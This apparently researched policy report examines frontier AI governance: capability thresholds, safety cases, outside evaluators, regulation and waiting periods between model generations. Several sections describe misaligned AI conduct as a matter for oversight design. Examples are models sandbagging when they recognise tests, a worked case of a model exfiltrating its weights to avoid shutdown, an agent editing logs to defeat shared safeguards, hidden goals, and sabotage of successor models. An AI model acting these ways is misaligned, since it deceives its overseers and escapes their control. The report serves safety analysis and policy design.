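| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but permitted o3, which was considerably more capable. Kaplan found the same pattern in Anthropic's models, and warned that a limit on pretraining alone could encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning. Badly designed rewards can teach a model to get a high score by any means available, so the limit might lead developers to build more dangerous models that still comply with it.

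This is a good reason not to use perplexity alone, but Pachocki did not propose that. Perplexity may also be more relevant to monitoring than to general ability. Kaplan acknowledges that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down where a monitor could read it. He would combine several measures, including general benchmarks, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and records of how much AI speeds up research. A developer would have to satisfy all of them. Such a combined test is harder to manipulate than a single number, but also harder to write into a treaty.

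### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

On 30 November OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman set out two principles in *People must remain in control of the future*. One is to limit how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, though the limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The other is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman think the criteria for the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

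The limit on superiority goes further than most company frameworks, because it would apply even to a perfectly aligned system. Altman and Brockman argue that something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". For example, an aligned system might recommend an economic reform that no economist can understand. People would then have to choose between obeying the system blindly and giving up the benefit.

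Perplexity cannot measure this limit directly. People are already worse than fairly small language models at guessing the next token, so by that measure AI would have passed us years ago. Someone would have to decide which abilities matter and how far ahead is too far, and Altman and Brockman leave that decision to society. Pachocki had likewise set no first limit and no date. Until someone sets a limit, the principles don't require any company to stop.

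Demanding proof at each threshold is closer to the strong form of precaution. Altman and Brockman want common standards so that cautious companies do not lose out, and mention that pausing some training in September put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage.

### Models that recognise a test

Thresholds based on behaviour work only if a model does its best when someone tests it, but a model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly. Suppose a company sets its threshold at success on half of a set of hacking tasks, and a model can do 60 percent of them. If the model recognises three tasks in ten as tests and fails those on purpose, it will score about 42 percent and appear to be below the threshold.

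Testers can train a copy of the model to do its best on similar tasks and see whether its score jumps. This works less well if the model can recognise that kind of training as well as tests, and Pachocki expects models to become more aware of both. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

The same problem affects tests of alignment. The average score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for Anthropic's small Haiku 5.5 model to 2.67 for its much larger Fable 5.2. But Kaplan cautions that the larger models are also better at noticing tests, so some of the improvement may come from models behaving better when they know they are being tested.

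Perplexity is harder for a model to manipulate, because testers calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to existing text, and they can do so before later training gives the model much reason to hide anything. A company could still manipulate the figure by choosing what to train on. Thresholds for AI research are more vulnerable to manipulation by models, which may be doing much of the analysis that the company uses to decide whether it has crossed them. Anthropic's policy recommends that developers at this stage treat key evidence as possibly manipulated by the AI.

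### Companies that revise their own thresholds

Companies that set their own thresholds can also change them. In October 2024, Anthropic decided that early signs that a model could copy itself and survive on its own would prompt further tests instead of automatically triggering stronger safeguards. It also extended the maximum interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. In May 2025, it narrowed the security standard for its third level of safeguards so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, eight days before releasing the first model to which it applied that level. In July 2026, it specified that the research threshold is not met if AI merely prevents progress from slowing.

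Anthropic gave a reason for each change to its policy, and some of the reasons are good. It concluded that early self-copying abilities did not justify the stronger safeguards, and that testing every three months had led to rushed tests. Nobody could have written perfect thresholds in 2023, and a company that could never revise them would have to spend money on the wrong dangers. Some changes made the policy stricter. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, the power to demand outside review of its risk reports.

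The July change is harder to assess. Anthropic argues that the threshold is meant to detect progress that feeds on itself, whereas steady progress may simply continue. That is a fair reading of its purpose, but AI could be doing most of the company's research without triggering the threshold. Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the arrangement depends on trust because the company can change the policy's contents at any time.

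The main problem with revisions is their timing, because a company has the strongest motive to decide that a threshold was badly drawn when a valuable model is about to cross it. Outsiders usually cannot tell an honest correction from a convenient one. California's SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish their frameworks, follow them, and explain any important change within 30 days. However, the state can only fine a developer for violating its framework, so a developer can avoid a fine by weakening the framework first.

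## Proving safety before release, and who checks the proof

Following a safety framework proves little if the company can rewrite it. People who want the developer to bear the burden of proof therefore ask for an argument that the particular model is safe, made before people rely on it. This is usually a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specific use. Nuclear operators write safety cases, and Britain has required them from offshore oil operators since an inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people.

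### A small safety case

A safety case is structured like a tree. The top is a claim about one system in one setting. Sub-claims together support that claim, and evidence such as test results and records supports the sub-claims. Safety engineers also look for defeaters, which are specific reasons a claim could be false even though the evidence looks good. The developer has to rule out each defeater or admit that it remains.

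Suppose a company wants a new model to work as a programmer on the company's computers for six months. The company worries that the model might copy its weights to an outside server and keep running where nobody can switch it off. The top claim is that this is very unlikely during the six months, and three arguments could support it.

| Argument | Evidence | Possible defeaters |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot do it | It failed all 50 exercises in which testers told it to copy its weights out | It recognised the exercises and failed on purpose; testers gave it poor tools; its skills improve within the six months |
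| Safeguards would stop it | Monitoring caught 90 of 100 staged attempts, and staff cut the connection within an hour | Some of its work goes unmonitored; a real attempt looks different from a staged one; an hour is too slow |
| It would not try | It made no such attempt in a million logged tasks, and researchers found no hidden aim | It behaves well only when it expects someone to look; the aim appears only in rare situations |

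Any of these arguments would be enough if it were certain. Since none of them is, the company has to combine them:

risk = P(it can) × P(it tries, if it can) × P(safeguards fail, if it tries).

For a weak model, the first factor, the chance that it has the necessary skills, may be as low as one in a million, and the company then hardly needs the other arguments. As models improve, that factor rises towards 1, and the case comes to depend on the safeguards and the model's goals.

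The evidence that a model cannot do a task also weakens before the model becomes able to do it. Fifty failed exercises are reassuring if the model got stuck on the first step every time. If it nearly succeeded, the testers have to rely on the number of failures, and at the usual 95 percent confidence level, 50 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 5.8 percent. To show by counting alone that the rate is below one in a million, they would need about 3 million exercises without a success.

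Whether safeguards would stop the model from copying out its weights depends partly on speed. If the weights take up 2,000 gigabytes and the company caps outgoing traffic at 10 gigabytes an hour, copying them takes more than eight days, so a response within an hour would come in time. If the model finds an uncapped connection that carries one gigabyte a second, copying takes 33 minutes, and a response that takes an hour would be too late.

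In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) met similar problems when they worked through a case for a fictional robotics company that uses an AI coding agent. They had to consider the delay between detection and response, the possibility that the agent would become more capable during the period the case covered, and faulty code that had already shipped in products.

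The argument that a model would not try to cause harm is the hardest to support, because a model with a hidden aim would also behave well if it expected someone to check. A model that can recognise tests could hide its skills as well as its aims, which also weakens the argument that it is unable to cause harm.

### When safeguards fail together

Suppose the company has three safeguards against the model copying itself. An AI monitor reads its actions, a filter blocks suspicious commands, and a person reviews its code. Each of them misses one attempt in ten. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three miss the same attempt is

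0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in a thousand.

Suppose one cause, present with probability *c*, defeats all three safeguards. When it is absent, each safeguard fails independently with probability *q* = (0.1 − *c*)/(1 − *c*), so that each still misses one attempt in ten overall. The chance that all three fail is then *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*³.

| Chance of a shared cause | Chance that all three fail |
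|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 93 |
| 5% | 1 in 20 |
| 10% | 1 in 10 |

Even a 1 percent chance of a shared cause makes the company's protection nearly 11 times worse than calculated by the simple multiplication. In the last row, the second and third safeguards add no protection.

Shared causes of failure are easy to find in AI companies. The monitor and the filter may run on copies of the same model and have the same blind spots. The human reviewer may read the monitor's summary instead of the code, or the agent may be able to edit the logs that everyone relies on. Staff may also forget to switch a safeguard on. OpenAI had software that could have warned it about the Hugging Face attack, but did not run it on those tests.

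A company can reduce this problem by using different models for different safeguards and by keeping the logs where the agent cannot write to them. It can also test the safeguards together. If all three are independent, about one in 1,000 staged attempts should get past them. If about 50 do, the safeguards share a cause of failure, and the company should find it before claiming a failure rate of one in a thousand. But staged attempts reveal only the shared causes that the testers think of.

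### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

The misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a real example of this kind of argument. It makes eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Three concern how likely the models are to try to do serious harm, and two concern whether safeguards would stop them. The other two are that Anthropic has considered the right threats and that the risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned is low.

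The most worrying possibility is an unnoticed harmful aim that affects everything a model does. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe in that case, so its safety case depends heavily on the claim that such an aim is "very unlikely". It offers four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the details of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. Anthropic says each makes a hidden aim only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they support "very unlikely" only if they would not all be wrong for the same reason, and the three safeguards have the same problem.

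Reviewers should be especially suspicious of safety arguments based on experience with earlier models. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that a widespread assumption that the plane was safe because the type had flown for 30 years had weakened its safety case. A new AI model differs from its predecessor far more than one Nimrod did from another.

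According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had become less confident since its previous report in February and raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that a classifier, which screens for dangerous content, had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. Anthropic then revised its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A safety case can thus go wrong after it is written if a safeguard it describes is not working as its authors believe.

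In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's misalignment argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

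The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

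METR therefore accepted the conclusion but not the proof. It relied on the argument that the models were not capable of doing the harm. If the builder had to demonstrate safety, this kind of agreement would probably not be enough for approval, because the reviewers supplied the best argument themselves, and it will weaken with each more capable model until it no longer holds.

In May, METR (2026) had likewise agreed with what Anthropic's February report concluded about automated research, but found the evidence inadequate to establish it. METR had much wider access for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which also judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low.

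A better-written safety case would help only up to a point. Barrett and colleagues warn that companies under time pressure can use AI to produce a coherent case that nobody involved really understands. They want decision-makers to show that they can explain the argument, predict what would follow if part of it failed, and say which parts they don't understand. Barrett and colleagues have not yet tried such tests on real decision-makers. The August report includes a review by Anthropic's own AI, Claude, which may find mistakes but can do little to settle whether Anthropic's models are trustworthy.

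### Who may look and who may publish

The developer knows the most about its system and has the most to gain if the system is judged safe. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and that no company makes public claims covering all the important questions about loss of control. She wants outsiders to investigate those questions as scientists would, instead of checking the company's claims one by one.

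An outside auditor has less to gain from approving an AI system than the company that built it, unless that company chooses and pays the auditor. In a 2013 paper, the economists Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested how much this matters with an experiment on polluting factories in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In the experiment, some factories were randomly assigned auditors instead. A central fund paid these auditors, and inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. AI audits differ in many ways, but an auditor chosen and paid by an AI company has the same incentive to report favorable results.

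METR avoids the most obvious version of this problem. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR still depends on that access, which a company could withdraw from an evaluator it disliked.

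Auditors can also arrive too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that outsiders have often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. By then, a misaligned model might already have sabotaged its successor from inside the company. The model may also recognise the test. Much of the risk depends on how the company monitors its models, which outsiders cannot learn from the model alone. Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from wider access, but the Hugging Face break-in supports its argument, since the agents did the damage long before any release.

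The proposed remedy is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with access close to that of an employee. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessors have, along with company computers and desks (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, in Japanese). OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

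| Arrangement | What the evaluators see | What the company can do to their findings |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report | The internal report only | Veto or redact them (it did neither) |
| METR's November assessment of research speed at Anthropic | Internal data and staff interviews | Redact any non-public information |
| METR's embedded staff at Anthropic | Nearly what the company's own risk assessors see | Require narrow redactions, but not veto publication |
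| OpenAI's four assessors | What each assessor's agreed scope covers | Redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but notes that Sam Altman promised employee-level access in September, and that an agreed scope falls short of it. A company that sets the scope can keep assessors away from a problem it already suspects. It can also do this unintentionally, as OpenAI might have done with the message board, since its leaders did not know what was happening there.

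In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

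Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap and make the danger worse. This is plausible for research methods, but a company that only wanted to protect its trade secrets would say the same thing, and readers cannot tell which reason applied to which redaction.

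Cotra's reasons for publishing evidence show what is lost when companies redact it. Competitors learn about one another's safety work mostly from public documents. Outside scientists, who gain less from fast progress than company staff do, need the evidence to take part in setting standards. Publication also lets people judge the evaluators. Without it, a company could pick a lenient one and nobody would notice. Much of this is possible without publishing everything. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. Where the evidence includes research secrets, a second evaluator or a government official could read the full version under a duty of confidentiality.

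Some critics doubt that embedded evaluators are a check at all. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

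The objection about staff numbers is hard to dispute. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with the internal documents. The charge of dependence is less convincing so far, given what METR's reviewers wrote about the August report, although publishing a criticism doesn't ensure that a company will act on it.

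Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. Bank examiners have legal authority, while METR's staff can warn Anthropic and, with some limits, the public, but cannot order the company to stop. Even with that authority, bank examiners can fail. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it collapsed in 2023, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had not pushed hard enough.

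### What the law requires in late 2026

Three sets of rules apply to frontier developers or soon will. They mainly require companies to assess their risks and disclose what they find.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | European Union, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Since August 2025; the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026 |
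| Whom the main duties cover | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with yearly revenue above $500 million | Much the same companies | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a risk summary with each new model; send the state summaries of the risk from internal use | Publish and follow a safety framework | Test the model, including by simulated attacks; assess and reduce its risks; keep it secure |
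| Reporting serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Can the authorities withdraw a model? | No | No | Yes |

None of these laws makes a developer wait for permission. California requires a large developer to disclose how much it used outside evaluators, but does not require it to use any. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. Its rule about internal use is useful because it covers the period in which the Hugging Face attack happened, although the summaries it requires every few months would not have stopped the attack.

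New York came closest to requiring proof of safety. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's.

The EU has the strongest powers. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its turnover. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, that is $1.5 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1 million for one violation. The EU's voluntary code of practice also asks for something like a safety case. Companies that sign it promise to give the Commission a report explaining why a model's remaining risk is acceptable, and normally to have independent evaluators test the model.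 They can release the model without waiting for the Commission to agree.

At the federal level in the United States, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, it creates no new regulatory requirements. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four promises:

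1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The Accord's main addition to American state law is the promise of an outside check, which covers training and the company's own controls as well as the finished model. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor or single method of testing, so each company can choose both. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

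The companies also promise to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so their auditors may start work before there is a common standard to apply. The Accord says it may make sense to turn its promises into law as the technology develops.

The government also reviews some models itself, under a voluntary framework that supports an executive order of 2 June. The framework is not public. In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Until then, outsiders cannot tell how strict the review is or whether it treats companies equally.

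### Approval modelled on aviation

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants the government to have the power to stop a model's release. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains that in 2023 and 2024 he preferred laws that only required disclosure, because nobody knew what form the dangers would take and early rules might have burdened companies while missing the real risks. By June 2026, when he published the essay, he thought the danger was clear enough for binding rules. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability had alarmed the security industry.

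He bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify an airliner before it carries passengers. A developer whose model exceeds a computing threshold would have to submit it to a qualified outside body, which would test it for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three arrive sooner. The government would review the results and could block or reverse the release if the risk was unacceptable. Developers would also have to protect their weights from theft and report safety incidents promptly.

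The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei would restrict the blocking power to the four risks and add protections against arbitrary or politically motivated decisions. Without such limits, a government could use the power against a model whose answers it disliked. He also says that stricter measures may be necessary if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

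The comparison with aviation fits some of these risks better than others. Unlike an airliner, a frontier model can behave differently when it is being tested, and it can do harm before it is released. The power to block releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened a month after Amodei's essay. It would also do little about automated research, because a company can use a model for that without releasing it. A rule that covered these cases would require a developer to get approval before using a model internally with access to anything important.

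Later events raised doubts about how firmly Anthropic supports the idea. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses a leaked bill the company drafted for Congress. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin objected that the bill would override significant parts of state law and seemed to set an enormously high bar before the federal government could block a model. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. He also listed costly decisions that he thought showed its sincerity, such as withholding its Mythos models from general release from February to June while it improved their safeguards. The dispute shows that the legal standard for blocking a model matters as much as the power to block it, because requiring officials to prove grave danger first moves the burden of proof back to those who object to the release.

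### Whether approval would be worth it

Aviation also shows the danger of capture, which happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and Boeing staff misled the agency about a new flight-control program. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Regulators then grounded the plane, for 20 months in the United States, which showed the value of being able to reverse an approval. With advanced AI, the first accident might be too severe for such a reversal to help.

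Amodei's option of private testers has a similar weakness. If developers could choose among authorised testers, the testers would compete for customers, and the easiest way to win them is to be lenient. The Gujarat experiment suggests that the government could address this by assigning testers at random, paying them from a fund that all developers pay into, and rechecking some of their work. This would cost little compared with training a frontier model, and none of the current voluntary arrangements includes it.

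The cost to small firms depends mostly on where the threshold is. Suppose approval costs $10 million. That would add 1 percent to a large developer's $1 billion training budget, but 50 percent to a start-up's $20 million budget. A threshold based on computing power would exempt the start-up, and California's revenue limit protects small firms in a similar way. The objection becomes stronger as training methods improve, because smaller developers will be able to build dangerous models below today's thresholds. Lawmakers would then have to either require those firms to get approval or leave their models unchecked. If they required approval, they could pay for the tests with public funds, which would also weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that precaution favours a few large companies.

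Delay is a drawback for everyone. Amodei himself complains that new drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through American and European regulators, and wants those regulators to be less sceptical of treatments that AI discovers. An AI regulator that took even one year would approve models that were already out of date. Approval would therefore need short deadlines, and testers who had followed the model from the start of training. This would make embedded evaluators useful preparation for approval, even if they are a weak substitute for it.

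The shortage of experts may be the biggest constraint. Few people can judge whether a frontier model is hiding something, and most of them work for AI companies or have friends who do. Even the EU's code excuses a developer from using outside evaluators if it has looked for qualified ones and found none. A regulator could hire from the companies at high salaries and bar those people from going back for some years. That would reduce conflicts of interest but put off some candidates.

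More fundamentally, experts do not yet know how to measure some of the risks. Cotra thinks that people are discussing verification and auditing before the science is ready, since there is no settled method for telling whether a capable AI would try to undermine human control. An official who had to approve a model would rely on judgement, as METR's reviewers did in October.

This is a reason not to demand proof of everything at once, but it isn't a reason to reject approval before release. Only a public authority can require evidence from every developer, read what companies remove from published reports and stop a model that fails. Testers can already measure a good deal about a model's ability to hack or to help someone make biological weapons, so a regulator could start by requiring approval for those risks. For loss of control, it could begin by requiring that evaluators get access and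 that their evidence be published. If it also demanded convincing proof that a model would stay under control, it would probably have to refuse the most capable models until the science improved.

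## Slowing development so that safeguards can keep up

Evaluators cannot yet say with confidence whether the most capable models are safe. A government or company could slow the work on those models, rather than refuse them outright, and use the extra time to improve the safeguards. In 2026 this approach became known as pacing the frontier. Companies would continue to develop AI, and customers could keep using the models they already have.

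### From a pause letter to a request for brakes

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The letter asked the laboratories to use that time to write shared safety protocols, and asked governments to impose a pause if the laboratories did not stop quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. No leading company paused, and no government required one to.

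In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But the letter calling for a pause also asked for shared protocols, which companies could have started writing that year.

*Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, suggested that a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous abilities should pause and tell other developers, who would pause related work too. They would all resume only when adequate safeguards were in place. Companies instead adopted their own safety frameworks, which do not oblige them to stop when a rival's model fails.

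*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, asks for much less than the 2023 letter. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories, who include Amodei, Jakub Pachocki and Jared Kaplan, warn that AI progress might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to control the results, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

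Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* stresses that the letter calls for preparation, not an immediate slowdown. People could therefore sign it even if they disagreed about whether a slowdown was already due. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Even so, nearly a quarter of the first 1,134 signatories were anonymous, according to a copy of the list that GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on 28 July.

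Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, examined the statement's claims in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They found evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research, but were less sure how much such research would speed up AI or how severe the risks would be. They still favour preparing, partly because a political backlash could otherwise produce crude measures such as broad bans on new data centres.

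### Amodei's plan

By September, Amodei wanted to slow AI development immediately. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face break-in also alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that was more capable but no better aligned could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet. He argued that researchers could now learn a great deal from existing models, and that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

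He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Agreements between companies would need government support, because competition law may forbid rivals from jointly limiting their progress. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon backed the plan, while President Trump rejected a slowdown. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI.

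On 30 November Amodei set out principles for an American law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). They include risk assessments, mandatory testing by the government or licensed outsiders, embedded evaluators, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. An agency could also block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that the essay proposes no specific values for these thresholds. Amodei considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first and people would lose its benefits.

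### What OpenAI and Anthropic did

OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face break-in with a two-week pause in August. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company also stopped running frontier models on its research computers for jobs that could execute code or reach the internet, and reviewed individual jobs before letting them resume. In September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for further safety and security work. It has not said how long that pause lasted.

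Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety progress was too slow. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company was moving more than 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring. Anthropic also put off the general release of some frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

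Anthropic also adopted a waiting period, a fixed time during which it may not use a new model to make later models more capable.

| Measure | What stops | What continues | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Smaller training runs and tests | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Safety and security work | Not disclosed |
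| Anthropic's delay | Pretraining of the next frontier model | Smaller-scale research, sales of existing models | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Use of a new frontier model to improve later models' abilities | Safety, alignment and security work | 14 days after each model's training |
| Amodei's proposed law | The same, at every frontier company, for models with significantly greater abilities | Safety work | 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend |

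Anthropic calls its 14-day rule an experiment. The Straits Times reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time, and that Amodei thinks even a short wait prevents a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

The exemption for safety work makes sense, since a waiting period achieves little if nobody may study the new model. But it also carries a risk, because for two weeks Anthropic may use its newest and least understood model on alignment and security, where sabotage could do great harm, while ordinary capability research has to wait. The company requires approval for internal use first, so the safety of the exemption depends on how reliable that approval is.

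### How a waiting period changes the pace

Suppose each generation of AI builds the next twice as fast as its predecessor did. The first takes 180 days, the second 90, the third 45, and so on. The table shows how long each generation takes if capability research stops completely during the wait.

| Generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 180 days | 194 days | 240 days |
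| Fifth | 11 days | 25 days | 71 days |
| Tenth | 8 hours | 14 days | 60 days |
| All ten together | 360 days | 500 days | 960 days |

A 14-day wait per generation lengthens the first generation by only 8 percent, but makes the tenth take about 40 times as long. Without a wait, the last five generations take 11 days in total, and people would hardly have time to test one model before the next arrived. A 14-day wait stretches those 11 days to 81, and a 60-day wait to 311. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control.

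A generation could not really take only eight hours, because training and experiments need time however clever the researchers are. If those limits kept every cycle above several months, a short wait would make little difference, but there would also be less need for one. The AI Futures Project regards this as an advantage, because people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself can accept a waiting period that they expect to delay development very little.

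But capability research would continue during the wait, because people and older models could still do it. If the previous model works at half the new one's speed, then in a 14-day wait it does work that would have taken the new model 7 days. Later in the sequence, an older model can finish the next generation before the newest model's wait is over. Under this assumption, ten generations take about 407 days with a 14-day wait and about 516 days with a 60-day wait, compared with 500 and 960 days if research stopped during each wait.

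More detailed modelling also suggests fairly short delays. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates the delay to the full automation of AI research and to the automation of nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days, by law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
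| 14 days, throughout the acceleration | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are the middle values of very wide ranges. The figures for the law assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. By the same modelling, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the rest of its research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

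Amodei's proposed wait alone would therefore not provide the extra year or two that he considers so valuable, though the qualified agency could lengthen it. The AI Futures Project has suggested a much stricter rule, under which companies could use a model in AI research only if it had been trained at least nine months earlier. This would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage that research or align its successor to itself.

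Amodei's waiting period would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so its effect would depend on how the law defined that phrase. If a company had to wait only after a 10 percent improvement, it could make several 9 percent improvements and never wait. Legislators could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed a waiting period, rather than with the last one the company trained.

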